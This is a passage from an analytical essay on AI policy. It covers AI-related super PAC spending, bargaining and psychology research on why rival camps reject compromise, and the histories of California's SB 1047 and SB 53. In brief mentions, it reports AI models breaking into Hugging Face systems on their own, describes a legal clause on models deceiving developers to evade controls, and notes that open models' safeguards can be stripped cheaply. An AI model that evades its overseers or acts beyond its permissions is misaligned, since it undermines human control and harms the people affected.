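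The left populists appeared to do best. Guardrails Alliance tried to defeat five candidates in the general election, and another group, Tomorrow Together, tried to defeat six. All of them lost. Gage records this as "11 for 11", but the Ohio senator Jon Husted was on both lists, so ten people lost. Nine of the ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so many would probably have lost even without AI money spent against them.

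Public First's results show the difficulty most clearly, because one network with the same donors and aims supported candidates of both parties. Gage names four Democrats it backed, including Wiener and Manny Rutinel, the sponsor of Colorado's AI law, and all four won. Four of the five Republicans it backed lost. The candidates' party mattered more than the network's money or its position on AI. If either of those had decided the races, the two groups should have done about equally well.

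Counting victories is misleading even without a wave election, because a super PAC can improve its record by giving to candidates who were going to win anyway. White shows this for Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency network, which won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. To measure what AI money achieved, researchers would instead have to compare the candidates it supported with similar candidates of the same party, in similar districts, who received none. They would also have to account for donors' tendency to choose promising candidates.

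The advertising was also a poor test of opinion about AI. Curi found that the two networks' television and digital ads largely avoided the subject, so a voter who switched sides after seeing one may have been responding to something else.

Local referendums on data centres are better evidence because voters were deciding on the issue itself, not on a candidate with a party label. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 measures across ten states. Conservatives and progressives could vote the same way for different reasons, such as electricity bills or distrust of the companies. But someone who opposes a nearby data centre may not support safety testing for frontier models, so the results are weak evidence of voters' views on the rules the two networks were fighting over.

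### How money hardens a divide

Funding can prolong a dispute by paying people to pursue it. Leading the Future says it is committed to several election cycles, and none of the three camps that spent money plans to stop. Their strategists need opponents to raise money against, and a compromise would leave some strategists with less work. This effect may not be large, because the same donors also pay people who understand legislation well enough to negotiate it.

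Money also makes it harder for legislators to stay neutral. Those who write safety bills may face millions of dollars of hostile advertising, as Bores did, and those who accept the industry's support may face Guardrails Alliance, which attacked a Democrat, Jimmy Gomez, as well as Republicans. A legislator with mixed views might do best to say nothing or to choose a side for protection. No one knows how many have done so. White argues that much of this leverage depends on lawmakers' fear, and that the losses in November have reduced it.

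The networks support both parties, which works against partisan division, but the election partly undid that effect. Public First spent money to build support among Republicans and ended up with mostly Democratic allies. Its cause may now look more partisan in Congress than the group intended.

### Explaining opponents by their donors

Each side can attribute the other's opinions to its funding. In *Republicans Are Paralyzed on AI, Met With Boos, and Slipping in Polls*, Rubin (2026) writes that the Republican Party is "captive to Silicon Valley Tech Bro mega donors". That explanation fits some Republicans better than others, since Hawley and Bannon belong to the same coalition as those donors but oppose them on AI.

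Critics of the safety advocates make a similar charge, that fear of AI is the product of a paid campaign that serves left-wing or "globalist" aims or protects OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors. This is partly true, since Coefficient Giving pays for much of the safety advocates' work and Anthropic funds a group that argues for rules the company favours. But the critics treat OpenAI and Anthropic as partners, although OpenAI's president is among the largest donors to the safety advocates' opponents. The campaign advertising of 2026 also cannot explain the public's concern, because so little of it mentioned AI.

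Safety advocates say the backlash against them comes from the industry. Johnston makes the most detailed case for this in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026). On 8 September 2026, an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning that drew 173 million views. Four days later, Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development. Attacks on safety advocates as "doomers" and "woke" then increased sharply. Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets, identified dozens of accounts spreading these attacks, and sorted their posts into nine lines of argument. Many of the most active accounts had links to Leading the Future, Andreessen's firm, other industry groups or the White House.

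Johnston's evidence supports the claim that people with ties to the industry did much to spread the attacks. It is weaker evidence of coordination, because angry people acting independently would probably also have produced a burst of criticism after a resignation seen by millions. Johnston looked for accounts that were promoting the attacks and did not analyse safety advocates' accounts in the same way, so readers cannot tell whether the backlash was more organised than the alarm that preceded it. Johnston also acknowledges that some of the heaviest posters had no known connection to the industry, that a few were on the left, and that safety groups are also well funded and deserve scrutiny.

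Campaign filings show who paid for an advertisement, and Johnston's data show who repeated an argument, but neither can show that anyone believes something because of the money. Donors look for people who already agree with them, so a funded advocate would often have held the same opinion without the grant. Evidence that the advocate changed position after being paid, or was told what to write, would support the accusation that money shaped the advocate's position. Johnston offers no such evidence about the critics of AI safety, and the critics, as Johnston reports their case, make the same inference from funding to motive.

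## When does hostility between groups stop a deal?

When one AI camp turns down another's offer, the refusal is poor evidence of the camp's motive. It may be acting out of hostility, fear of its own allies, distrust, or hope of better terms. A small worked example shows how these causes differ and how much hostility it takes to stop a deal that would benefit both sides.

### A worked example

Suppose sides A and B are negotiating over a bill that would give A 3 units of benefit and B 2. Without a bill, each gets 0. If each side cares only about its own benefit, they agree to the bill.

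Now suppose each side also dislikes seeing the other gain, and subtracts w times the rival's gain from its own, where w measures spite. At w = 0, a side ignores the rival's gain, and at w = 1, it dislikes that gain as much as it would like an equal gain of its own. B values the bill at 2 − 3w and refuses once w exceeds 2/3. A values it at 3 − 2w and refuses only once w exceeds 1.5. B may therefore refuse a bill that A accepts even if B is no more hostile, because B gains less from it than A does.

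Changing a bill's terms can sometimes overcome spite. If w is 0.8 for both sides, B values the bill at −0.4 and refuses. If the two sides amend the bill so that each gains 2.5, each values it at 2.5 − (0.8 × 2.5), or 0.5, and both accept. An even split works whenever w is below 1. If w is above 1, no division of the total gain of 5 can satisfy both sides, because their valuations add up to 5 − 5w, which is negative.

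B might instead resent only that A gains more. Gutmann and Thompson (2013), in *Valuing Compromise for the Common Good*, count this resentment among the common reasons for opposing compromise. Under the original bill, A gains 1 more than B, so B would refuse only if it subtracted more than 2 for that difference.

Pressure from allies can reduce the spite needed to stop a deal. If B's supporters punish it by 1 for dealing with A, B values the bill at 1 − 3w and refuses once w exceeds 1/3, half the previous threshold. If the punishment is greater than 2, B refuses even with no ill will towards A.

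B may also doubt that A will keep its word. Drawing on their work with peacemakers in Northern Ireland and the Middle East, Bland and Ross point out in *Relational Barriers* (2008) that the sides often have to make concessions in turn, so one must go first without knowing whether the other will follow. A camp takes that risk if it gives up state AI laws now in return for federal standards that an agency will write later. Suppose B gains 2 if A keeps its promise but loses 3 if A breaks it. B should then refuse unless it thinks A is more than 60% likely to keep its promise.

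Finally, B may expect to get a better deal later. If it sees a 60% chance of a later deal worth 4, and otherwise expects nothing, waiting is worth 2.4 on average. That is more than the 2 it would get now, so B refuses even without hostility.

| Reason for refusing | B refuses when | What might change B's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Spite alone | w is above 2/3 | Terms that move some of A's gain to B |
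| Spite and punishment by allies | w is above 1/3 | Public support for the deal from people B's allies respect |
| Distrust | The chance that A keeps its word is below 60% | Guarantees, or concessions that both sides make at once |
| Hope of a better deal | The chance of the later deal is above 50% | Evidence that the later deal is unlikely |

B's refusal looks the same to an observer in all four cases. The observer can learn more from how B responds when the terms change. If A offers a firm guarantee and B still refuses, distrust becomes a less likely explanation.

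### Judging an offer by its author

The example assumes that B knows the bill is worth 2. In practice, B has to estimate this, and the estimate may depend on who proposed the bill. Reactive devaluation means thinking less of an offer because an opponent made it. The psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger studied it during the Cold War, and *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) reviews the early experiments. In one, researchers asked pedestrians in the San Francisco Bay Area about a plan for large cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons. When the researchers said the plan came from Ronald Reagan, 90% thought it was even-handed or good for the United States, compared with 80% when they credited unnamed policy analysts and 44% when they credited the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

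Another experiment concerned a dispute at Stanford over the university's investments in companies doing business in apartheid South Africa. Students compared two partial measures and tended to rate whichever one the university was supposedly about to adopt as the smaller concession. Hostility may not fully explain this, because people sometimes prefer what they can't have to what they can.

*Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) reports the effect in a violent conflict. Both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs thought less of a Palestinian plan when the researchers said it came from the other side. When the researchers credited a proposal to Israel's dovish government, Jewish hawks also saw it as relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, while Jewish doves did not. The hawks treated their own government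 much like an opponent. Safety advocates who regard Anthropic as a traitor to their cause might react to its proposals the same way.

An offer can become less attractive to the side that made it once the other side accepts it. In *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction to a concession*, Israeli Jews read about a concession that Israel had proposed to the Palestinians. They viewed it more favorably when told that the Palestinians had rejected it than when told that the Palestinians had accepted it.

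Some of this is reasonable. A Soviet leader would hardly have proposed cuts that he expected to weaken his country, so the pedestrians could infer something about the plan from his name. But it is a mistake to assume that whatever helps an opponent must hurt oneself, which is false of any deal like the one in the example. We can't tell from the experiments how much of the fall from 80% to 44% was sensible caution and how much was this mistake. They do suggest that attributing a proposal to a neutral author can preserve much of the support it would lose under an opponent's name.

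### Imagined extremists and watchful allies

People also overestimate how extreme their opponents are. The research group More in Common surveyed 2,100 Americans just after the 2018 midterm elections for its report *The Perception Gap*. Democrats and Republicans each believed that about 55% of the other side held extreme views, but the true share was about 30%. Someone who thinks most opponents are extremists will expect them to break promises and to use any gain to push for something worse. In the example, B would think A less likely to keep its word, and could refuse the deal without any spite.

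This error may be smaller in AI policy. Party supporters mostly hear from the other party's loudest members and rarely from its many moderate voters, but the AI camps are small, and a lobbyist's opponents are often as committed as they seem. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, sceptics and worried experts could describe each other's arguments accurately. Still, someone who knows the open-source camp only through Andreessen's manifesto might be surprised by the Carnegie statement.

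Politicians can also misjudge their own side. *Public Support for Cross-Issue Compromises in the U.S.* (Hopkins, Lendway and Sigler, 2025) describes earlier research on legislators who were offered part of what they wanted. A legislator who wants a gas tax of 1% should prefer 8% to the current 10%, yet sizeable minorities of legislators opposed such compromises because they feared that their party's primary voters would punish them. That fear was exaggerated, since only voters who disliked the details of a compromise punished politicians for supporting it. But an exaggerated fear can still lead a legislator to reject a deal.

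Hopkins and colleagues ran four surveys of 5,250 people in total, including two samples of political activists. Each respondent judged packages that paired one liberal policy with one conservative policy, such as legal status for unauthorised immigrants with a requirement for photo identification at elections. Respondents supported 47% of the packages and 53.4% of the policies when considered separately, so packaging reduced support slightly. People were less willing to accept a package that meant losing on an issue they cared about. Among activists, donors were generally less willing to accept these deals than non-donors.

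Both results matter for AI policy because members of the AI camps care far more about AI than most voters do, and their super PACs depend on donors. A politician who compromises on AI may therefore annoy few voters but most of the donors who fund AI campaigns. However, the surveys asked about hypothetical packages, none of which involved AI.

Bland and Ross think that divisions within each side often decide whether peace is possible. Moderates need to cooperate with moderates on the other side without losing their own public to the hardliners. Each side's negotiators may therefore have to help the other's, for instance by letting them claim a visible victory. Spite makes this difficult, because helping means giving a rival something to celebrate.

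### Moral conviction and sacred values

Some people refuse compromise because they see the question as one of right and wrong. The psychologist Linda Skitka calls such an attitude a moral conviction and distinguishes it from one that is merely strong. In 2005, she and her colleagues asked small groups to agree on a procedure for settling a contested issue. Groups whose members disagreed about something they saw as moral were less friendly and had more trouble agreeing even on a procedure. Hopkins and colleagues cite later work in which moral conviction led people to bargain more aggressively and to oppose politicians willing to compromise on Social Security.

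Spite and moral conviction call for different remedies. In the example, A can win over a spiteful B by offering it a larger share. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) tested whether such offers work on people who hold a sacred value, meaning something they refuse to trade for any benefit.

They surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. All opposed the compromises in question, but only some opposed them absolutely. For instance, 46% of the settlers said it was never permissible to give up part of the "Land of Israel", however much the Jewish people would gain. The researchers called these people moral absolutists. They then gave each participant one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal:

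- The basic version required a painful concession. In one deal, Palestinians would recognise the Jewish people's sacred and historic right to Israel.
- The sweetened version added a material benefit, such as $1 billion a year from Israel to Palestine for ten years.
- The symbolic version added a concession by the other side on one of its own sacred values. In the same deal, Israel would recognise the Palestinians' right to a state and apologise for the wrongs done to them.

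The money made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition, while other participants became less hostile to the deal. Ginges and colleagues think the absolutists took offence at the attempt to put a price on a moral commitment. Spite can't explain their reaction, because the payment made the deal better for Palestinians and worse for Israel, which should have made a spiteful Palestinian like it more.

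Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect. They cut the odds of intense anger and disgust by nearly half among absolutist students, and the odds of intense support for violence by three-quarters among absolutist settlers. Participants were no more confident that anyone would carry out the deal, so greater trust does not explain the change. Spite might explain part of it, since the adversary was giving up something precious. Ginges and colleagues prefer the explanation that people can bear a sacred loss more easily when their opponents suffer one too.

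A technology can become a sacred value. The University of Michigan's *Religion a potent force for cooperation, conflict, research shows* describes a 2010 study of Iranians who considered their country's right to a nuclear programme sacred. They more violently opposed giving up the programme when the deal included substantial aid or relief from sanctions.

Nobody appears to have measured how many people in AI policy hold such values, and the disputes between AI camps are not wars over land. But a developer who regards the freedom to study and share software as a right might see cheap computing power, offered in exchange for limits on releasing weights, as a bribe. A safety advocate might feel the same about research money offered for dropping a demand for safety tests. The Carnegie statement of 2024 came closer to a symbolic exchange, because defenders of openness and more cautious signatories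 each conceded a point of principle.

### How much does dislike matter?

Dislike between parties affects how people treat each other. *Tribalism in America*, a set of experiments with 1,210 Americans in May 2019, used games with money to compare how people treated supporters of their own party and the other party. It found more partisan bias than studies from the Obama years had. But giving an opponent less is a weaker sign of hostility than the spite in the bargaining example. Someone with w = 0 may give an opponent nothing and still accept every deal that benefits them both. Only someone who would give up a benefit to stop an opponent from gaining has a w above zero.

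Reducing dislike may do little for compromise. In *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?* (2023), Broockman, Kalla and Westwood ran five experiments on affective polarisation, which is dislike and distrust of the other group rather than disagreement with its views. In four of them, participants played three rounds of a game with a partner they believed belonged to the other party. The partner received some money and could send part of it to the participant. The researchers tripled whatever the partner sent, and the participant could return a share. Some participants had partners who sent a large amount each round, and others had partners who sent nothing.

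Meeting trusting partners made participants feel much warmer towards the other party and more comfortable with the idea of meeting its supporters. But the warmer feelings did not change their support for democratic norms or their loyalty to their own party's legislators. In one experiment, participants then read about a member of Congress from their own party who had voted either along party lines or with the other party. Those who had met trusting partners did not favour bipartisanship any more than the rest.

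A later experiment in nine countries asked some participants to name three things that supporters of their favourite and least favourite parties had in common. The University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* reports that the exercise improved feelings towards opponents by 3 to 10 points on a 100-point scale. It also made people less willing to discriminate against opponents and strengthened their support for democratic principles. Across all nine countries, the increase in willingness to compromise that the university also reports was not statistically significant once the researchers had corrected for testing several outcomes. The exercise had no clear effect on any of these attitudes in the United States.

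Both studies measured what members of the public thought shortly after a brief exercise, so they give little evidence about negotiators who have fought each other for years. The exercises also mostly reduced hostility, so increasing it might still do damage. But if the results carry over to AI policy, making the camps like each other more would not be enough to produce an agreement. In the example, lowering w to zero does not remove B's distrust of A or its expectation of a better deal.

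### When refusal is right

Some deals deserve refusal, although the example so far has treated every missed deal as a loss. In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010), the philosopher Avishai Margalit argues that people must never make a "rotten" compromise, meaning one that sets up or maintains a regime of cruelty and humiliation. His examples include the United States Constitution's accommodation of slavery. He thinks people should judge all other compromises on their merits, and accepts that a just person may sometimes have to give up some justice for peace.

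Few AI bills come close to this standard. Neither permitting most open releases nor licensing a handful of frontier labs creates a regime of cruelty. A deal that gave a government AI tools for persecuting a minority might create one. Safety advocates could reply, correctly, that human extinction would be worse than any cruel regime, but a bill on AI safety usually raises or lowers the chance of disaster, and people have to weigh chances against other things. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's near-certainty of catastrophe doesn't need Margalit's rule to reject a deal that lets companies build superintelligence, because they would already consider it far worse than no deal.

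Gutmann and Thompson are more worried about people who reject compromise too often. They describe an "uncompromising mindset" that combines standing firm on principle with mistrust of opponents. They think it suits election campaigns and protest movements but does harm when legislators bring it into government. Groups on each side of AI policy debates campaign and lobby at the same time, so the attitude that pleases their donors may make it harder for them to negotiate.

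Gutmann and Thompson also reject the common rule that people may compromise on interests but never on principles. Most principles can be partly fulfilled, and people who insist on fulfilling one completely often get none of it. Gutmann and Thompson would ask whether a compromise, or any feasible alternative to it, improves on the status quo, including whatever would happen if legislators did nothing. They accept that a bill can be an improvement today and still prevent a better one later. But anyone who rejects a bill for that reason is relying on a forecast, and supporters can answer with their own, for example that rejecting it would harm future cooperation.

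### Two choices that may be permanent

Each side of the open-weights dispute argues that the other wants something irreversible. Safety advocates point out that nobody can recall released weights. Opponents of licensing say that licensed companies and the officials who issue the licences will defend the system, so no legislature may ever repeal it. Each side therefore has a reason to reject a deal that looks acceptable today.

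Some invented numbers show how the arguments fit together. Suppose releasing a model would bring a benefit of 10 if it is harmless and a loss of 50 if it is dangerous, and the chance of danger is 10%. Releasing it now is worth (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 50) = 4 on average. A year of testing would reveal whether the model is dangerous, but the delay would reduce the benefit of a harmless one to 8. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 on average, because a dangerous model would never be released. Waiting is better, even though immediate release would on average do more good than harm. If the possible loss were only 10, immediate release would be worth 8, making it the better choice.

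This calculation assumes that regulators will allow the release once tests show that the model is harmless, which opponents of licensing doubt. If regulators allow it with probability q, and the public otherwise never gets the model, waiting is worth 7.2q, which exceeds 4 only if q is above about 56%. Two people who agree about how dangerous a model is could therefore still disagree about a testing rule, because only one of them expects a temporary restriction to end.

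The history of American airlines gives each side some support. From 1938, airlines needed approval from the Civil Aeronautics Board to fly between states, and the board admitted no new major carrier over the next forty years. Critics of AI licensing fear that it would protect established firms in the same way. But Congress voted in 1978 to deregulate the industry, and the board closed at the end of 1984. Legislatures can repeal a licensing system, though it may take decades, while nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. The danger from a released model may still fade if defences improve.

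Developers keep releasing weights while the camps argue. A safety advocate who rejects a weak testing rule because released weights are permanent will see more releases in the meantime. Permanence is a reason to refuse only if the weak rule would make a stronger one less likely. Waiting is less risky for the open-source camp, since federal policy currently favours open models. But a serious attack with an open model could lead Congress to pass a harsher law than the camp could negotiate now.

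A licensing law with an expiry date may not answer both worries. Bland and Ross warn that parties often accept a temporary agreement because they expect different things to follow, then abandon it when events disappoint them. Open-source developers might accept such a law expecting it to lapse, while safety advocates expect Congress to renew it. Either side could be right, since Congress repeatedly renewed several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 before they lapsed in 2020. The camps could reduce the uncertainty by agreeing in advance which test results would lift the restriction on a model.

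## Why did California's first AI safety bill fail and its second pass?

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, has taken two bills on frontier-model safety through the California legislature. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. Wiener, Newsom and several of the same lobbying groups were involved both times, but the text changed a great deal. The different outcomes suggest that people did not judge the bills only by who was behind them.

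### What the bills required

The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer had to adopt a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. The developer also had to take "reasonable care" to keep the model and modified copies of it from posing an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did $500 million of damage.

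The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is mainly a disclosure law. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, but they decide most of its contents. Both bills included protections for employees who report dangers.

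| | SB 1047 (final text) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Safety protocol, reasonable care, shutdown capability, yearly outside audit | Published safety framework, public report on each new model |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban on release |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
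| Modified open models | Original developer must guard against dangerous modifications; anyone who spends over $10 million on large-scale further training takes on the same duties | No specific duty over other people's modifications; modifiers fall under the law only if they use 10^26 operations themselves |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30%, plus damages | Up to $1 million per violation |
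| Supporters | Center for AI Safety, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio | Encode, Secure AI Project, California's labour federation, Anthropic |
| Opponents | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, Google, Meta, OpenAI | California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, Chamber of Progress |

For a model that cost $100 million to train, SB 1047's penalties would have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

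### Which objections were accurate?

The open-source camp had one strong objection that no amendment removed. Developers who publish weights cannot control what others do with them, yet SB 1047 would have held them to a standard of care for modified copies. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) mostly criticises the bill's opponents but accepts that the bill would have made open release harder if a jury found it careless to release a dangerous model without restrictions. At the time, someone could strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Supporters could cite this as a reason for the rule, but it also let open-source developers argue that they could not comply.

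Critics also found flaws that legislators later fixed. Under the version of 16 May, someone could alter another company's model indefinitely without taking over responsibility for it. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned that requiring a "kill switch" would end open-source AI, because nobody can switch off a model that others have downloaded. Wiener had said in July that the shutdown duty applied only to models within the developer's control. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), the venture capital firm, correctly replied on 2 August that the text set this limit for modified copies but not for the original model. The final amendments extended the limit to the original model.

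The claim that developers might go to prison was exaggerated. Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, organised a letter saying that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Wiener called this "categorically false", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. At the time, the bill did require developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, which could mean up to four years in prison, as Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* pointed out. But perjury means knowingly stating something false, so an honest mistake about misuse would not count. Andreessen Horowitz argued more carefully that company officers would have to swear to judgements about uncertain risks and might face prosecution for leaving out a risk. Legislators removed the perjury clause in August.

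Some complaints were truer of the bill's earliest text than of later versions. Critics said that developers would have to "prove" their models safe, although by the summer the bill required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean certainty. But an early version on LegiPlex, a site that tracks legislation, required developers to determine before training whether they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, which is much closer to proof. Start-ups also had more to fear at first. The version that the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed set no minimum cost and could also cover models trained with less computing power if they were likely to perform as well as the largest ones. The $100 million minimum later removed most of that danger.

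Andreessen Horowitz was wrong to say that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The bill imposed duties on developers, and people who modified a model counted as developers only if they used more than a set amount of computing power, a threshold that the firm's own letter quoted. The bill's $100 million threshold applied to the cost of training one model, so the firm was also wrong to argue that many start-ups would cross it because they had raised more than that from investors.

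The two sides also disagreed about how much new liability the bill created. Kohler and Klaus argued in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) that developers already had to take reasonable care under ordinary negligence law, so the bill mostly spelled out an existing duty. In its August letter, Andreessen Horowitz had argued that software contracts often block negligence claims for purely financial losses, and that the bill added large fines and court-ordered shutdowns. Both points are sound, because the bill relied on an existing standard of care but would have given the state new ways to enforce it.

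### What each side called the other

Wiener compared the fight to that between the Jets and the Sharks, the rival gangs in *West Side Story*. "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is," he told Fortune (2024), days after publicly accusing Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz of "inaccurate, inflammatory statements". Other supporters went further. Lovely's *Lies and deception* accused Andreessen Horowitz of "outright lies", and The Nation (2024) said that some technology leaders were "blatantly misleading the public". An opposing newsletter, From the New World, wrote that the bill would "intentionally destroy" start-ups and open-source AI.

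Some of these accusations are better supported than others. Readers can check the charges of misrepresentation against the bill, and several are correct. Nothing in the bill suggests that its authors wanted to destroy open-source AI, and they amended it several times to protect open-source developers. But supporters who dismissed the opposition as dishonest risked overlooking its accurate points, such as the gap in the shutdown clause.

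### Whom the amendments won over

Anthropic changed its position the most. In July 2024, it offered to support SB 1047 if legislators amended it. It objected mainly to a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division, that would write detailed guidance, and to penalties for poor safety practices that had not yet caused harm. In August, legislators removed the division and mostly limited lawsuits to cases where harm had happened or was imminent. Anthropic (2024) then told Newsom that the bill was about halfway between the original version and Anthropic's proposal, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was "not certain of this". It still disliked the rules on audits and the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred.

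Anthropic seems to have judged the bill by its contents, since it listed its objections in advance and softened its position when legislators addressed some of them. Self-interest may also have influenced it. The bill required safety policies much like the one Anthropic already had, so complying would have cost it little while forcing less careful rivals to spend more. But Google and OpenAI had similar policies, and neither came to support the bill.

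Other critics changed their positions less. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two Democratic members of Congress from California, praised the "great improvements" but still opposed the bill. They argued that the science of testing was too immature to support such a law, and that a model banned from release in California could reach Californians from another state. *From the New World* claimed that legislators had eliminated the Frontier Model Division "in name only". The claim was hostile but had some basis, since Anthropic also noted that some of the division's powers had passed to another state agency.

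Brookings judged that one of the concessions, limiting lawsuits before harm occurred, "significantly decreases the protective power" of the bill. In return for giving up a good deal of enforcement, Wiener got a lukewarm letter from one company. Anthropic thought the bill's supporters had caused some of the opposition themselves by paying too little attention to unnecessary burdens "until very late in the process". People who form a view of a bill early may not reread it months later.

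### Newsom's reasons

SB 1047 failed because Governor Newsom vetoed it. The Senate had passed it 32–1 in May 2024, and both houses had approved the final text in late August. Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the argument that a state should not regulate such risks. He objected mainly to the bill selecting models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

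The veto message never mentions open-source AI, the subject of much of the public fight. The reasons it gives do not fully explain why Newsom signed SB 53, which, like the vetoed bill, selects models by computing power and ignores how people use them. The legislature even states in SB 53 that smaller models may become dangerous and need a further law. Other influences may have mattered. Lovely reports that Andreessen Horowitz had hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist, but that does not show that the lobbying changed his decision.

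### What changed in a year

After the veto, Newsom set up the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its three leaders included Fei-Fei Li, one of the most prominent opponents of SB 1047. The group's final report, in June 2025, found growing evidence for risks such as AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. It recommended that companies disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers.

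The group did not endorse a bill, but SB 53's supporters used its report to defend the text almost clause by clause, as the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) records. They also borrowed its motto, "trust but verify", which Kohler and Klaus had used in October 2024 to describe SB 1047's approach. Like the neutral analysts in Lee Ross's experiments, the working group may have made the ideas easier for opponents to accept. But its recommendations were also milder than SB 1047, so the change of source cannot fully explain SB 53's success.

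Wiener's new bill did not require audits or a shutdown capability, and it did not ban the release of dangerous models. Late amendments narrowed it further by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removing contractors from the whistleblower protections and limiting some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025).

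This narrowing could affect whether developers must report incidents like the OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. SB 1047 would have required a report when a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

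New evidence persuaded at least one opponent. Dean Ball, who later worked on the AI Action Plan, began writing against SB 1047 the day after its text appeared. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast, that he had thought its liability rules premature and its computing threshold a poor way to choose which models to cover. He was also less sure than its supporters about what the catastrophic risks would be. By the end, he saw a "plausible case" for the bill and opposed it only moderately. Then, in September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Ball concluded that superhuman coding or mathematics was near and that serious risks could arrive sooner than he had expected.

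Ball also credited "mutual understanding" with the people behind SB 1047. But he also preferred the contents of SB 53. Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that Ball sees transparency rules and whistleblower protections as useful in almost any future, but fears that more ambitious rules could lock in mistakes. Ball compromised by supporting SB 53 even though it still contained the computing threshold he had tried to remove. It is impossible to tell from his case whether the evidence, the conversations or the milder text mattered most.

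SB 53 may also have passed partly because people were tired of the fight, or busy with the attempt in Congress that summer to block state AI laws. Ball remembered German and Japanese journalists calling him about SB 1047, while SB 53 set off few arguments on social media. A milder bill would also have attracted less attention, and nobody seems to have measured how much each of these mattered.

### Less hostility or smaller demands?

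Most of the evidence suggests that SB 53 passed because it required much less than SB 1047. Business groups did not change sides. The state's chamber of commerce welcomed the veto of SB 1047 (CalChamber, 2024) and opposed SB 53 too. The Senate passed an early version of SB 53 by 37–0, before the Assembly added the disclosure duties, but LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a final vote of 29–8. Another possible explanation is that the camps had learned to trust each other. Ball's account supports this, as does the absence of a public campaign like the one against SB 1047.

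Inaccurate objections also continued, but this time they did not start a public fight. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, attacked SB 53 for a $100 million threshold that was not in the final text and for burdening start-ups that the safety-framework rule did not cover. It also repeated Newsom's earlier complaint that the law should be based on what models can do and how people use them.

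The response to SB 53 is consistent with Richard Ngo's theory that safety advocates had provoked organised opposition by threatening open models. The bill gave developers no specific duty over what others did with their released weights, and the official list of its opponents does not include any open-source group, Andreessen Horowitz or Y Combinator. But firms can oppose a bill through their trade associations, and SB 53 also required less of closed developers than the first bill had, so these absences do not prove that open models were the reason for the earlier opposition.

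The camps were still hostile to each other when SB 53 became law. Leading the Future, the tech right's super PAC network, had launched a month before Newsom signed it. New York's RAISE Act soon met the same pressures. The version legislators passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after its sponsors agreed to drop the ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and bring most of the text into line with SB 53. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an office to oversee developers. By then, Leading the Future had already announced its campaign against Alex Bores, one of the sponsors. Smaller demands were enough to get the governor's signature in both states, but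 they did not end the fight in New York.

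## Why have the camps not struck a federal bargain?

Safety advocates want a federal law on frontier models, and accelerationists want Congress to preempt state AI laws. Each camp could help the other get what it wants, and people close to both have proposed that trade. By early December 2026, Congress had passed neither measure.

### The moratorium of 2025

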